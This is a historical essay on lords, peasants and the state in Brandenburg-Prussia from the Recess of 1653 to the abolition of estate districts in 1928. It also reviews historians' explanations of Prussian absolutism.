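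The calculation understates the lord's share because it leaves out the labour the farmer still performed. After paying for one day, he owed nearly two more days a week with a team. *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia* reports a 1719 appraisal that put the full labour service of a large farm at 20 taler a year. On that basis, the remaining days were worth about 13 taler. If the farmer had paid cash for all of them, the lord would have received about 25 or 26 taler and the household would have kept about 32, a little under half. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years, but it is a fairer measure of what lordship cost a family.

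In bad years, the household's share also fell much more steeply than the harvest. Suppose the rye yielded only two and a half times the seed, and its price stayed the same. The harvest would be 60 bushels. Seed and payments to the lord and state would still take about 52.5, leaving the household 7.5 bushels instead of 31.5. The family would lose about three-quarters of its share, although the crop had shrunk by less than a third. If the price of rye rose, the family would lose slightly less, because the farmer could meet his cash payments with fewer bushels.

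In 1624, before the war, the direct tax on a typical large farm was worth about three bushels of rye. A century later the state took about thirteen from a farm at Stavenow, while the grain rent had hardly changed and the labour service was slightly lighter. The villagers were paying more than their great-grandparents had, but the increase went to the Elector's army, not to the lord. Taxes had been far heavier during the wars of the 1650s and 1670s, when Hagen thinks they probably reached unbearable levels.

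Earlier historians were right that the villagers paid for the army, but wrong to assume that lords were also taking more from them at the time. In the decades when the tax burden was heaviest, lords had trouble collecting even their old rents, partly because villagers had little left after paying their taxes.

### Where villagers lost ground

Some villagers had less bargaining power than a ploughman in the Prignitz. After the war the government restored strict serfdom in the Uckermark, including in many of the crown's own villages, and did the same in many crown villages in the Neumark. It could be casual about a person's freedom. In 1644 Frederick William ordered that a stable boy sentenced by a court to a flogging should become a serf instead.

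Themenportal Europäische Geschichte prints the Uckermark nobles' description of their rights for the statute of 1683. The nobles said that their subjects had to work whenever the lord told them to, daily if he wished, and nearly everywhere had to bring their own food. A serf could not sell his farm or put a substitute in his place. His children owed service for as long as they remained servants and had not set up on their own under the same lord, whereas a child in the Mittelmark owed three years. The nobles had every reason to claim broad rights, but according to Hagen the government confirmed them. For those who could not get away, the law was as harsh as Carsten and Rosenberg said.

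Many serfs had escaped, though, and the lords could not replace them with others, so they leased large numbers of empty farms to free tenants on short terms. They continued to do so throughout the eighteenth century.

Outside the districts of strict serfdom, the main legal loss was in property rights. Most farmers had owned their holdings by inheritance before the war, but few settlers could afford to rebuild a ruined farm after it. In the Uckermark, the buildings, tools and essential livestock cost a landlord about 431 taler around 1700, compared with 260 in 1622. Where the lord paid for everything, he owned the buildings and livestock, and the farmer and his heirs had only the right to use them (*Lassitentum*). Hagen calls this the war's most important legal consequence for the peasantry, but adds that it changed little in daily life, because even farmers who owned their holdings could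 not sell them or divide them among their children. This may understate the loss, since a family that did not own its house or plough team was in a weaker position whenever it quarrelled with its lord.

The loss of land is harder to explain away. Between the end of the war and the early eighteenth century, lords in the Mittelmark took over farmland equal to 573 large holdings. This made up about a quarter of all the manor land there in 1800. In the Uckermark the share was 22.5 percent. Hagen reports these figures in a footnote, together with a count of holdings in the Mittelmark:

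| Mittelmark | 1725, compared with 1624 | 1750, compared with 1624 |
|---|---|---|
| Full farms | down 10 percent | up 2 percent |
| Cottagers' holdings | down 42 percent | up 10 percent |
| Labourers without fields | up 100 percent | up 300 percent |

Much of the land that lords absorbed was probably lying empty, so most of them could have taken it without evicting anyone. The Elector's complaints of 1667 and 1670 show that some did evict people. But taking the land also hurt people who had never farmed it. By 1750 there were about as many full farms as before the war and four times as many labourers without fields. The grandsons of men who might have had their own farms in 1660 worked for wages, at a time when wages had stopped rising.

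The Recess had tried to discourage nobles from absorbing derelict peasant holdings by making them pay tax on any they took over. Under King Frederick William I (r. 1713–1740), the government backed away from requiring lords to resettle every farm in its old form. In 1755 his son, Frederick II, responded in the *Memorandum to the Administration of Electoral Brandenburg on the Landlord-Peasant Relationship* to reports that nobles were still adding vacated village farms to their own land. He prohibited the practice because the crown collected taxes from these farms and recruited soldiers from among the farmers' sons. He also wanted contracts to specify how much labour a farmer owed, and hoped to make the remaining serfs personally free subjects. A century after the Recess, strict serfdom survived in parts of Brandenburg but had not spread across the whole territory.

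### After 1700

The lords' position improved once the population recovered. By the 1710s the population of Brandenburg had just passed its pre-war level. Farmers who had spent years rebuilding their holdings could now lose them by refusing to pay what they owed, and labourers faced more competition for work. In the 1730s Berlin had about 80,000 inhabitants, of whom 6,000 to 8,000 were beggars.

The labour statutes changed accordingly. In 1722 the government froze the real wages of farm servants in the Mittelmark at roughly the level of 1683. The earlier statute had required country people to marry and settle by twenty, which limited how long a lord could keep them in compulsory service. The new one raised the age to twenty-five, giving lords five more years of cheap labour. In 1735 the government extended compulsory service in the Altmark from three years to the time of marriage.

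Coercion of this kind had failed in the 1680s but worked better in the 1720s, because a servant who disliked the terms now had fewer places to go. The older claim is therefore partly right, since the nobles still held the legal powers they had kept in 1653 when the labour market turned in their favour. But the Recess had created few of these powers. Compulsory farm service and the three-day labour week were both older than the war, and a later king set the terms of 1722 and 1735.

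Villagers could also still appeal to the ruler's courts, a limit on the lords' power that the lords had not been able to remove in 1653. In the eighteenth century the government generally held that a lord could not raise rents above their pre-war level. In the 1760s Major von Kleist, the owner of Stavenow, demanded that his farmers haul wood, and he jailed and beat some who refused. Friedrich (2003), reviewing Hagen's *Ordinary Prussians*, describes how several villagers petitioned the king. A royal commission upheld Kleist's right to the service in principle, but the supreme appeal court made him lighten the burden and stop the beatings.

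### Stavenow and the other estates

Hagen's calculation of the harvest depends on a single estate, Stavenow. Its records are exceptionally full because several noble families preserved them, and an estate with good records may also have had better managers than most. Stavenow lay in the Prignitz, where most villagers were personally free and had been unusually defiant during the Thirty Years' War. The war ruined its owners, the Quitzow family, who sold the estate to the Blumenthals, a family in favour at the Elector's court.

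Friedrich thinks that at least some other estates must have had conditions like those at Stavenow. This is surely right, but it does not establish how common such conditions were. Friedrich's few criticisms of the book concern its length, its index, a missing article and the use of the English word "gentry" for the Junkers, not its picture of village life.

Hagen offers better support by comparing Stavenow with eight other private and crown estates, which together included dozens of villages. On all nine, rents on rebuilt large farms tended to fall below their pre-war level in the second half of the seventeenth century. Lords had restored the old rents on six estates by the early eighteenth century, but the reductions on the other three were permanent. Two of the six, Boitzenburg and Badingen, were in the Uckermark, so even in the district of strict serfdom lords had to accept lower rents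 for a time.

The tax figures are less certain. Farmers at Freyenstein, also in the Prignitz, hid part of their crop from the assessors, as farmers at Stavenow did. But in 1710 an official named Luben von Wulffen reported to the crown that some villages in the monarchy paid too little tax and others too much, and he denounced corrupt officials and the mistreatment of farmers. Hagen takes this as a warning against too cheerful a view of the period, though he finds it unclear which regions the complaints referred to. A household in an overtaxed village would have kept a smaller share of its harvest than one at Stavenow.

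Later research has tended to support Hagen on how lords and villagers dealt with each other. *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia* cites Lieselott Enders's 1992 history of the Uckermark in support of the view that lords had to negotiate. Markus Cerman, who transcribed the statute of 1683 for Themenportal Europäische Geschichte, compared it with records from a lordship in Bohemia. In one, a villager named Martin Hübner avoided compulsory service for years by wandering the country. When his lord's officials finally placed him with an employer, he ran away again. They jailed him in 1590, then released him on bail after he promised to report for service with the others the following February.

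The evidence is thinnest for the Neumark, where the settlement of August 1653 was harsher than the Recess. Hagen has no series of rents from there to compare with Stavenow's. He can point only to the village of Sandow, where dues in the mid-eighteenth century were not unusually high, and to the wage increases the government granted in 1687 after the villagers' protests.

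## What did the nobility gain, and how long did they keep it?

For half a century after 1653 the Junkers struggled to collect even the rents and services the law allowed them, so they benefited from the settlement mostly through other privileges. Their manors paid no contribution, their courts judged the villagers, and many of them chose the village pastor. From 1713 the king preferred nobles for officer posts, and from the 1770s the state helped them borrow. Over the same period they lost their diets and their control of taxation, and the army took money and young men from their villages.

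### What the tax exemption was worth

The Stavenow records allow a rough estimate of what a lord saved. In 1719 the manor sowed 1,224 bushels of rye, barley and oats, according to *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia*. An average large farm there sowed 48 bushels and paid about 11.2 taler a year in direct taxes. At the same rate per bushel, the manor would have owed about 285 taler. But the tax register listed little more than half of what the farmers sowed. If the assessors had applied the register's rate to everything the manor sowed, it would have owed about 510 taler.

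An appraiser put the estate's lease value at 3,800 taler a year in 1719, so the exemption was worth 7 to 14 percent of that. The estimate combines figures from 1719 to 1733 and assumes that the manor's soil was no better than the farmers'. The saving was large, but a lord with too few ploughmen could easily lose more than that.

Nobles in East Prussia, the old Duchy of Prussia, did not keep this advantage. King Frederick William I, the Great Elector's grandson, imposed a land tax there, the *Generalhufenschoß*, which Gothelf describes as the first direct property tax to reach the territory's rural nobles. *Handschriftliche Anweisungen Friedrich Wilhelms I. (des „Soldatenkönigs“) an die Generalhufenschoß-Kommission*, in German History in Documents and Images, contains the king's instructions to the tax commission, dated 23 April 1716. He wrote that he would fix the crown as firmly as a "Rocher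 von Bronse", a rock of bronze, and leave the Junkers the "wind" of their diet. They could talk as much as they liked, provided that he got the tax. The East Prussian nobles lost their exemption before those of Brandenburg, although they had bargained much harder over taxation.

### Authority in the countryside

Besides his court, a lord had local police authority, which let him keep order, make arrests and enforce government regulations. As patron, he also influenced the choice of pastors and, later, schoolteachers.

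Patronage also cost money, because the patron had to help maintain the church and school. Ohno (1980), in *Modernization and Local Self-Government in Prussian Germany*, describes a nineteenth-century shoemaker in Upper Silesia who acquired a poor 16-hectare estate with full rights of patronage. He could not pay for them and had to ask the authorities to remove the estate's special status.

The *Landrat*, or district councillor, stood between the villages and the central government and was typically a landowner in the district he ran. Gothelf calls the East Prussian Landrat one of the most powerful local administrators. He led the district's assembly and had to see that people obeyed royal edicts and met their military obligations. With the diets gone, the office was the nobles' best remaining way to influence government. They could no longer refuse a tax or a levy, but the Landrat, who was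 one of their neighbours, helped decide how to distribute the burden.

Landräte had considerable freedom until the king intervened, and some abused their position. In 1755 Frederick II learned that several in the Prignitz had freed their own estates from haulage duties and shifted the work onto others, including the crown's own villagers. He ordered the provincial administration to dismiss them after a short inquiry.

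Frederick William I could not watch every district. Gothelf finds that he lacked enough loyal officials in East Prussia, and that the native elites resisted many of his reforms. His authority there was not secure even in the last decade of his reign. In 1812, the government tried to make the Landrat an agent of the central state, something like a French subprefect. This provoked violent objections, and a cabinet order suspended the plan in May 1814.

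### What the nobles lost

The nobles of the Altmark and Mittelmark held their last assembly in 1683. By then they had also lost much of the money they had invested in the old tax system. Before the Thirty Years' War, wealthy families had lent savings at interest to the estates' treasuries. Hagen writes that these investors were lucky to recover a third of their capital, without interest, by the 1670s or 1680s.

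The richest families also lost the crown estates they had held as security for loans to the Electors. After 1679 the government stopped using crown estates to reward nobles and leased them to commoners who farmed them for profit. The crown's revenue rose, and nobles lost one of their surest ways to make a fortune.

The state also interfered with the grain trade. The Recess had let nobles export their grain and allowed a general ban only in urgent need and after consultation. Frederick II, who ruled from 1740 to 1786, used the army's grain stores to steady prices at home, buying when grain was cheap and selling when it was expensive. He also banned exports in years of high prices, when Junkers with grain to sell stood to earn the most.

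The army's demands on the villages probably did the most damage. *Two ages of seigneurial economy* argues that the state was taking money and labour that the nobles might otherwise have claimed.

### Posts in the army and the administration

Government service at first offered the nobles few posts, although older accounts present it as their compensation for these losses. In 1689 the army had slightly more than a thousand officers, by Hagen's figures, and nearly a third were Huguenots, French Protestant nobles recently arrived as refugees. That left fewer than 700 posts for everyone else in all the Elector's lands. As late as 1720, the higher civil service had only about 500 posts in the whole monarchy.

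Brandenburg's nobles had no monopoly on these jobs. The Great Elector welcomed high nobles into his service, especially if they shared his Calvinist faith, but most Junkers were Lutherans. He relied heavily on foreign nobles and commoners, as the exceptions he had reserved in 1653 allowed.

Frederick William I changed the policy after 1713, enlarging the army and giving nobles preference when he appointed officers. Hagen thinks this must have relieved many of the poorer families. But the king also forced young nobles to serve, and he paid them badly. The French expression "to work for the king of Prussia" meant to work for almost nothing. Under Frederick II an officer or official could become well off, but only if he reached high rank after years of living on very little.

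By the late eighteenth century, only about 15 percent of nobles obtained a military education, even though the officer corps was seen as the natural career for them. No larger a share qualified for the civil service, and two-thirds had no prospect of a post in the state administration. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the state supported the nobility as a class, though a family needed only one successful son to gain useful connections.

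### The families that profited and the families that vanished

Of 259 noble families in Brandenburg in 1540, about two-thirds had died out or disappeared by the late eighteenth century. Hagen thinks it highly probable that most of these were lost between the Thirty Years' War and the early eighteenth century. Some would have ended anyway because they had no sons, so the figure does not measure ruin alone. But it means that many of the families for whom the deputies bargained in 1653 were gone a century later.

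War debts forced many owners to sell their estates cheaply. The buyers included soldiers who had grown rich on plunder and favourites of the Elector's court. The Quitzows, for example, sold Stavenow to the Blumenthals, and by 1719 it belonged to the Kleists. Foreign nobles and newly ennobled commoners also replaced older families. Hagen therefore calls the eighteenth-century nobility a new class in important respects. It was a service nobility. Many of its members owed their standing to the king's army or administration, and they competed for his favour with educated commoners as well as each other.

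Even among the families that survived, the gains went to a minority. At best the upper third received sizable incomes from large estates or state patronage. Most of the rest were small squires, junior officers, minor officials or managers of other people's estates. Some took up writing, and some fell into poverty. A tax exemption was worth hundreds of taler to the owner of a manor like Stavenow, but very little to a noble with a few fields and nothing to one without land.

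### Fiefs become property, 1717

The kings also changed the terms on which nobles held their estates. Those who held fiefs still owed the ruler armed horsemen in wartime, although the militia dispute of 1656 had shown how little this service was worth. Frederick William I decided to take money instead.

In his edict of 5 January 1717, King Frederick William I demanded 50 taler a year for every horse a fief owed. In exchange, the fief became the noble's own property and daughters could inherit it. The king also gave up various fees and penalties, along with his right to take back an estate when the male line failed. This was a much larger concession than the one in 1653, when the Elector had only widened the circle of male relatives who could inherit. Male relatives kept their own claims, however, and could still object if the owner wanted to sell.

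The king expected the nobles to agree, but according to an archival guide published by the German archives portal Archivportal-D, most of them objected or refused. The guide attributes much of the trouble to differences between the territories. The nobles also had a financial reason to object, since they owed a horse only when the ruler called for one but would owe the money every year.

On 17 April the king reduced the charge to 40 taler for the deputies of the main Brandenburg districts. He then negotiated with each territory separately, as his grandfather had done, and sent soldiers to enforce his demands where talks failed. Each negotiation ended in a written assurance between the king and representatives of the estates. The nobles were still represented, but they could not keep the old arrangement by refusing to sign. The king gained a permanent income for his army, and Brandenburg's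 manors now paid a light but regular direct tax.

### Recruits from the villages, 1733

In 1733 Frederick William I gave each regiment its own recruiting district, or canton. Until then some regiments had taken more men than they could use while others went short. His order of 1 May to one commander, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Introduction of the Brandenburg-Prussian Canton System of Military Recruitment*, assigned the regiment 7,790 hearths (households), about 780 for each of its ten companies.

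Recruits had to swear an oath to the king, the regiment and the company. Pastors read the order from the pulpit and named the villages that belonged to the regiment. The commander kept a list of men who had fled or hidden and had to try to get them back.

The king forbade recruiters to take any man who had a house and farm, and threatened the commander with disgrace for disobeying. This protected the people who paid the contribution. The burden fell instead on farmers' sons and farm servants, whom the lords also wanted for compulsory service at the manor. In peacetime these recruits spent a fairly short period on active duty and then worked at home except during the annual manoeuvres, so the lords did not lose their labour entirely. But the army now had a standing claim on young men whose labour the manorial system had reserved for the lord. The king also kept recruiting foreigners, which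 limited the number of men he needed from the villages.

### Frederick II and the peasant farms, 1755

Frederick II's order of 1 November 1755 against absorbing village farms arose from abuses in the Prignitz, where some nobles had used a government settlement scheme as a pretext for taking over farms. They put poor settlers on part of the land, treated them as serfs and gave them no proper contracts. Most of them soon ran away.

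Earlier edicts already forbade such seizures, so Frederick II ordered the provincial administration to undo them and resettle all the land with free peasants on inheritable contracts. He also told it to set the dues and services that each noble could claim, following local custom or, where there was none, the custom of neighbouring districts. Nobles could not invoke a historic right to demand whatever they pleased. The king said he was glad to protect the nobles' rights, but that the general welfare came before private interests.

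This went well beyond the Recess, which had only taxed nobles on the derelict farms they absorbed. In their introduction to the order, the editors judge that Frederick II had real but limited success. Village lawsuits against lords increased during and after his reign, partly because his court reforms made suing easier.

### Cheaper credit and better farming

Frederick II also did more for the nobles than his predecessors had. He wrote that their stock was so good that it deserved to be preserved in every way. Göse, Börsch-Supan and colleagues use this remark as a chapter title in their essays on the king and Brandenburg. In the 1770s and 1780s his government set up credit institutions called *Landschaften*, which lent to noble landowners on favourable terms.

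Many nobles needed such loans because they divided inheritances among their children. The heir who kept the estate had to pay off his brothers and sisters, often with borrowed money. But the same customs made borrowing difficult, since a lender might want the signatures of everyone with a possible claim to the estate. Fewer nobles used the new institutions than their need for cash would suggest.

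Landlords who could invest did well after 1763, when grain exports boomed again. They increased their yields with new crop rotations, hired day labourers, and bought more horses and oxen. The Stavenow appraisals in *Two ages of seigneurial economy* show the result.

| Stavenow | 1719 | 1763 | 1808 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual lease value or appraised income, in taler | 3,800 | 5,884 | 14,043 |
| Share of itemised income from villagers' labour services | 24% | 22% | 18% |

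The taler lost a ninth of its value in 1764, so the real increase was somewhat smaller. Even so, the estate's income nearly quadrupled while its owners came to depend less on unpaid labour. This helps explain why, when the state abolished subjection, the Junkers fought less to keep the villagers' services than to be well compensated for giving them up.

### How the villagers bought their freedom

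Napoleon's defeat of Prussia in 1806 forced the government into reforms it had long avoided. The table lists when each main privilege formally ended, with dates from German History in Documents and Images and Ohno.

| Privilege | Formal end | Years after the Recess |
|---|---|---|
| Subjection of villagers | edict of 9 October 1807 | 154 |
| Manorial courts | ordinance of 2 January 1849 and law of 26 April 1851 | 195–197 |
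| Exemption from a substantial land tax | 1861 | about 208 |
| Manorial police over villages | County Ordinance of December 1872 | 219 |
| Separate estate districts | law of 27 December 1927, in force 30 September 1928 | 275 |

The edict of 1807 immediately ended subjection, and with it strict serfdom where this survived. Labour contracts based on a villager's subject status were to expire in 1810, as German History in Documents and Images' *Das preußische „Oktoberedikt“ von 1807* explains. The government argued to the nobles that free markets in land and labour would raise the value of their estates, and it let them enter trades previously closed to them.

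Personal freedom did not settle who owned the farms. German History in Documents and Images' *The Prussian October Edict of 1807* points out that villagers with temporary tenures could now lose their land to the manor, and that many did. For others, an edict of 14 September 1811 set the compensation due for full ownership. A farmer with hereditary rights owed his former lord a third of his land or an equivalent payment. If his rights were not legally hereditary, he owed half, even if his family had held the farm for generations. German History in Documents and Images' *The Prussian Regulation Edict of 1811* gives these terms and notes that a declaration of 1816 changed them in important ways.

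Under the terms of 1811, a farmer with 35 hectares and hereditary rights would have kept a little over 23 hectares, while a neighbour with a farm of the same size but no hereditary rights would have kept 17.5. Many settlers had accepted weaker rights after the Thirty Years' War, and where their tenure was not hereditary in law, their descendants could lose a further sixth of the farm.

The nobles had kept their right to labour services in 1653, and a century and a half later they exchanged it for land they could own outright. About 12,000 knightly estates gained some 1.5 million *Morgen* of land (roughly a quarter of a hectare each) in compensation, by Ohno's figures. The average estate received about 32 hectares, nearly the size of a large village farm. The estates also took most of the common land when the government divided it under an ordinance of 1821, and peasants received no more than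 14 percent of it.

### The land tax that took fifty years

Prussia also owed France a war indemnity of 120 million francs. On 27 October 1810, the king and his chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, announced that the land tax would extend to previously exempt land and apply to the crown's domains too. Officials would draw up a new land register (*The Prussian Finance Edict of 1810*, German History in Documents and Images).

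In the edict, Hardenberg tried to persuade the nobles as well as command them. He argued that they could no longer be accused of escaping public burdens at the expense of their fellow subjects. The new tax would cost less than the knight service their estates had originally owed, and it would replace the existing charges for that service. Landowners in much of the monarchy already paid a land tax. Hardenberg was in effect proposing to reopen the settlement of 1717, which had replaced the nobles' duty to supply horsemen with a small fixed payment.

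Conservative opponents defeated the plan, and the state did not impose what the editors call a "halfway realistic" land tax on large estates until 1861. The exemption therefore lasted more than fifty years longer than subjection. A villager born free after 1807 could buy out his obligations to the lord and pay tax on his reduced farm for the rest of his life without the neighboring manor ever being taxed at a comparable rate.

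### Courts and police

The revolution of 1848 permanently ended the lords' courts. The new constitution of December 1848 and a local government law of March 1850 also set out to abolish the lords' police authority over the villages. Conservative governments reversed this between 1852 and 1856. A law of 14 April 1856 again gave lords police authority in their former villages as well as on their own land, and let them appoint the village mayors and assessors.

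The County Ordinance of 13 December 1872 took these powers away. Villages could now elect their own mayors, subject to the Landrat's approval. Police duties passed to the heads of new cantonal districts, whom the provincial governor chose from a list drawn up by the county assembly. Ohno dates the ordinance to 31 December, but the title of a history he cites has the correct date.

Historians disagree about how much this changed. Paul Schmitz, writing in 1910, thought it removed the last remnant of the old order from the villages. Heinrich Heffter and Karlheinz Kitzel, whom Ohno follows, point out that large landowners filled most of the new posts and dominated the committee that ran each county. Schmitz was right that a noble could no longer police a village simply because he owned the manor, but in many places the same man was probably still in charge.

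### The last privilege

After emancipation, the manors became local government districts separate from the villages. In an estate district (*Gutsbezirk*), the owner was the local authority. The inhabitants had no council and no vote in local elections, although they could vote for parliament. Commoners could now buy knightly estates, so this privilege came with the property and was not limited to nobles.

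Estate owners could use the boundary between estate and village to avoid paying poor relief, which workers could claim from a place after living there for two years. One landowner told the Prussian parliament in 1890 about an estate owner who had barracks on both sides of the boundary and moved the workers across it every 21 months so that neither side ever had to support them.

This trick cannot have been universal. In 1888–89 the estate districts of the eastern provinces spent 3.4 million marks on poor relief, not much less than the 3.9 million that the far more populous villages spent. Other complaints were about dependence on the owner. In 1912 the owner at Antonienhütte, a Silesian mining district with about 10,000 people, made the inhabitants buy electricity from the mine's power station. They paid far more than people in the next village, whose supply line ran through the district.

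In 1891 Ludwig Herrfurth, the minister of the interior, got a law passed for merging some of the 15,612 estate districts in the east with villages. Each merger needed the consent of the county committee, where large landowners had the most influence. By the First World War only 641 districts had disappeared by one count, or 964 according to a minister. In Pomerania 36 percent of the population still had no local vote.

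The republican government that took over Prussia in November 1918 promised to abolish the districts but took nine years to do it. Villages often opposed merging with them too. A conservative deputy who had been Landrat in the eastern Prignitz in 1919 said he had consulted about 70 village mayors and 36 heads of estates, and that only two of each were in favour. He wanted to preserve the districts, so his account may be selective, but the villagers' reasons were plausible. They feared having to pay for the estates' roads and bridges, and established farming families did not want farm workers to outvote them.

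The government first planned to abolish the estate districts as part of a general reform of local government, which needed a two-thirds majority. The right and the Communists blocked it for opposite reasons. In December 1927 the governing parties brought in a narrower bill that needed only a simple majority, and the Communists voted for it. The number of estate districts in Prussia fell from 11,894 on 1 January 1928 to 275 on 1 August 1930, and most of those left were forests.

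Hans Rosenberg saw this as the final removal of manorial lordship from Prussian administration. The owners lost their local authority but kept their land, and many large estates survived until the mid-twentieth century.

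## Did the bargain cause Prussian absolutism?

The Brandenburg nobles held their last general assembly thirty years after the Recess, but they kept their courts for almost two centuries. Many historians have explained both facts by an exchange in which the nobles gave up their share in governing the country in return for freer control over their villagers. When Hagen attacked this compromise thesis in 1989, it had hardly any opponents in East or West Germany or in the English-speaking world. If the exchange produced Prussian absolutism, other princes whose nobles held similar power over villagers should have gained similar authority, and princes who gave their nobles nothing should have failed to gain it.

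### Versions of the thesis

Otto Hintze, a historian of the Prussian administration, treated the compromise as a cause of absolutism in a 1913 essay on the Hohenzollerns and the nobility, but never as the whole cause. In a 1906 essay, which Johannes Kunisch discusses in Heinrich's collection, Hintze called it one-sided and false to see class struggle as history's only driving force. He wrote that conflicts between peoples had mattered far more, and that outside pressure had always shaped a state's internal structure. Read together, the two essays present the bargain as Brandenburg's way of adapting to a foreign threat.

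F. L. Carsten and Hans Rosenberg looked for domestic causes of Prussian absolutism. According to *Calvin's Crown* (Mitchell 2012), a US Military Academy thesis, Carsten described an "enduring alliance" in which the nobles gave the ruler more power to tax, he used the money to build an army, and they used their control of the villagers to profit from selling grain to the West. Rosenberg paid more attention to the officials. In his account, the Elector first tried to divide the nobles in his service from those who stayed on their estates. When that failed, he cooperated with the nobility.

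In 1979 the East German historians Günter Vogler and Klaus Vetter explained Prussian absolutism in Marxist terms. They described the old government of prince and estates as a "veiled noble dictatorship", which absolutism turned into an open one, run by a single noble in the interest of all nobles. They thought the nobles needed this change because capitalism was growing in western Europe and their own villagers were resisting, if only by working badly or refusing labour services. The British Marxist Perry Anderson gave war a larger role in *Lineages of the Absolutist State* (1974). He argued that military pressure from the more advanced western monarchies, above all Sweden, forced eastern nobles to accept strong states, which then helped them keep the peasants tied to the land.

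The Marxist version is hard to test because Vogler and Vetter called the purpose of absolutism "objective", so the nobles did not have to intend it or even like it. The nobles' protests against the Elector's taxes in the 1660s and their bitter grievances of 1683 therefore do not count against the theory. *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia* objects that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the Junkers were an irresistible power and then explains the outcome by that power. The article also points out that most of the people who designed Prussian economic policy in the eighteenth century were university-trained commoners. The nobles who helped carry it out had similar training and, in Hagen's view, put the interest of the state before the privileges of their class.

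Ernst Opgenoorth's survey of earlier research, also in Heinrich's collection, suggests why the compromise thesis lasted so long. German and French historians mostly approved of absolutism as an early form of the modern state and thought the estates held it back. British and American historians tended to regret the defeat of assemblies that might have grown into parliaments. Marxists saw a feudal class defending itself against a rising middle class. Historians from all these traditions could accept the compromise thesis and disagree only about whether the bargain of 1653 was a good thing.

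### Two dates in the textbooks

Textbooks still repeat the thesis. In Macmillan's *Brandenburg-Prussia*, the Elector makes a deal with the Junkers of each province. They let him collect taxes, and in return he exempts them from taxation and gives them "complete control over their enserfed peasants." The passage gives no date for the deal, but *A History of Western Society* dates it to 1660.

Macmillan's version does not fit the Recess, which still allowed villagers to appeal and confirmed an exemption the nobles already had. It fits Cleves even less, since landlords there had few serfs to control.

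In 1653 the Elector did not yet have a large army, so a grant of money could have helped him create one, but the grant was temporary. By 1660 he already had the soldiers, and a bargain struck then could only have confirmed power he was already using. Neither date fits the compromise thesis, which requires a voluntary exchange that came before the army and gave the Elector permanent taxes.

### War and exposed territory

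Gordon Craig, a historian of the Prussian army, attributed absolutism to war. According to Mitchell's summary, Craig argued that Brandenburg needed an army for defence and expansion, and that the army's rising cost led to centralised rule. This explanation fits the order of events after 1655 much better than the compromise thesis does, because the permanent army and its taxes grew out of the Northern War.

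Evidence from other countries also links war and taxation. In *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, Karaman and Pamuk (2013) tested several explanations of why some early modern states collected more tax than others. Interstate war and the growth of towns both increased a state's capacity to tax. Whether a state had a representative or an authoritarian government made no significant difference when they considered it alone.

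The sociologist Philip Gorski, whose argument Mitchell follows, replies to Craig that a dozen or so German principalities similar in size to Brandenburg faced similar dangers. War can explain Prussia's unusual development only if Prussia was in unusual danger. Hasan's review of Gorski, *The Disciplinary Revolution* (2022), quotes Gorski asking why the great military state arose in Prussia and not in Saxony or Bavaria.

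Geography is part of the answer. Early in his reign the Elector wrote that he stood between the King of Sweden and the Emperor, waiting to see whether they would leave him what was his or take it. Few German princes had to watch so many frontiers. The contrast with Bavaria is also weaker than Gorski's question implies. Bavaria's full diet last met in 1669, fourteen years before the last assembly of the Brandenburg nobility. But Saxony's diet continued to meet and vote taxes, even though Saxony had suffered badly in the Thirty Years' War.

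The political scientist Karl Dietrich Bracher raised a different objection in 1963, that Hintze was using history to argue against parliamentary government in his own day. Hintze had written in 1906 that a continental power like Prussia could not let its army depend on changing parliamentary majorities. Bracher's criticism is fair to make of what Hintze wanted for the German Empire, but it does little to weaken his account of the seventeenth century. As Kunisch points out, Bracher accepted that foreign affairs had dominated the politics of princely states before the French Revolution.

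### An Elector with distant lands

Hagen gives more weight to what Frederick William wanted. He thinks Brandenburg could have returned after 1648 to its pre-war form of government, in which prince and nobles shared power, and that most of its nobles would have preferred this. It didn't happen because the Elector wanted to unite Brandenburg with his lands in Prussia and on the Rhine under one regime. That required a permanent army, and the army required taxes that a damaged country could hardly pay.

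An exchange of December 1650 shows how unfamiliar this ambition was. The Elector's privy councillors told the Brandenburg estates that his lands were now "limbs of one head" and had to support one another. The estates answered that Pomerania, Prussia and Cleves would hardly help them in a dispute over Brandenburg's borders, and that Brandenburg should likewise stay out of the quarrels of "foreign provinces". Peter Baumgart, who cites the exchange in Heinrich's collection, says that at first only the Elector and a few trusted advisers had the idea of a single state.

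Frederick William could also draw on several territories for resources. When he began to rebuild his army in 1644, Brandenburg was too poor to pay for it, so he soon turned to Prussia and Cleves. Each assembly could refuse him money, but it could not stop him from using troops that another territory had paid for.

It is hard to separate this explanation from the one based on war. Frederick William inherited most of his scattered lands, and he would have needed soldiers just to keep them. Baumgart finds that he had no finished programme for absolute government and that his conflict with the estates developed in stages. On this reading, Hintze was wrong to call the result a historical necessity, and Carsten was wrong to see despotic caprice in it. The Elector wanted an army, and each time the estates stood in the way, he took over a little more of what they had controlled.

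### Calvinist officials and discipline

In 1613 Elector John Sigismund, Frederick William's grandfather, converted from Lutheranism to Calvinism, but hardly any of his subjects followed him. Baumgart writes that Calvinism in Brandenburg remained the religion of the court and its officials. Hintze nevertheless saw the conversion as a turning point in a 1931 essay, because he believed it had brought western European ideas of statecraft to a backward country.

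*The Disciplinary Revolution* (Gorski, 2003) makes religion part of a general theory of the state. It argues that Calvin and his followers developed effective methods of social control, including communal surveillance, imprisonment and bureaucratic office-holding, which became a model for the rest of Europe. In the Low Countries, this discipline spread from below, through local communities. *Political Consequences of the Protestant Reformation, Part II* (The American Interest, 2017) reports Gorski's finding that Dutch communities agreed to pay heavy taxes for common purposes, and that Dutch military spending per head was among the highest in Europe. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the dynasty imposed discipline from above.

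Religion could have strengthened the Elector in two ways. First, it might have made his Calvinist officials unusually diligent and honest. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and the sociologist Max Weber thought this made them look for signs of salvation in hard work and worldly success. Second, a Calvinist prince had little in common with a Lutheran nobility, so he looked for servants among fellow Calvinists, many of them foreigners with no ties to the local estates. Mitchell thinks he used their loyalty to strip the Lutheran landowners of political power. Gorski's later book, *The Protestant Ethic Revisited*, has a chapter on religious conflict and the autonomy of the state under the Great Elector.

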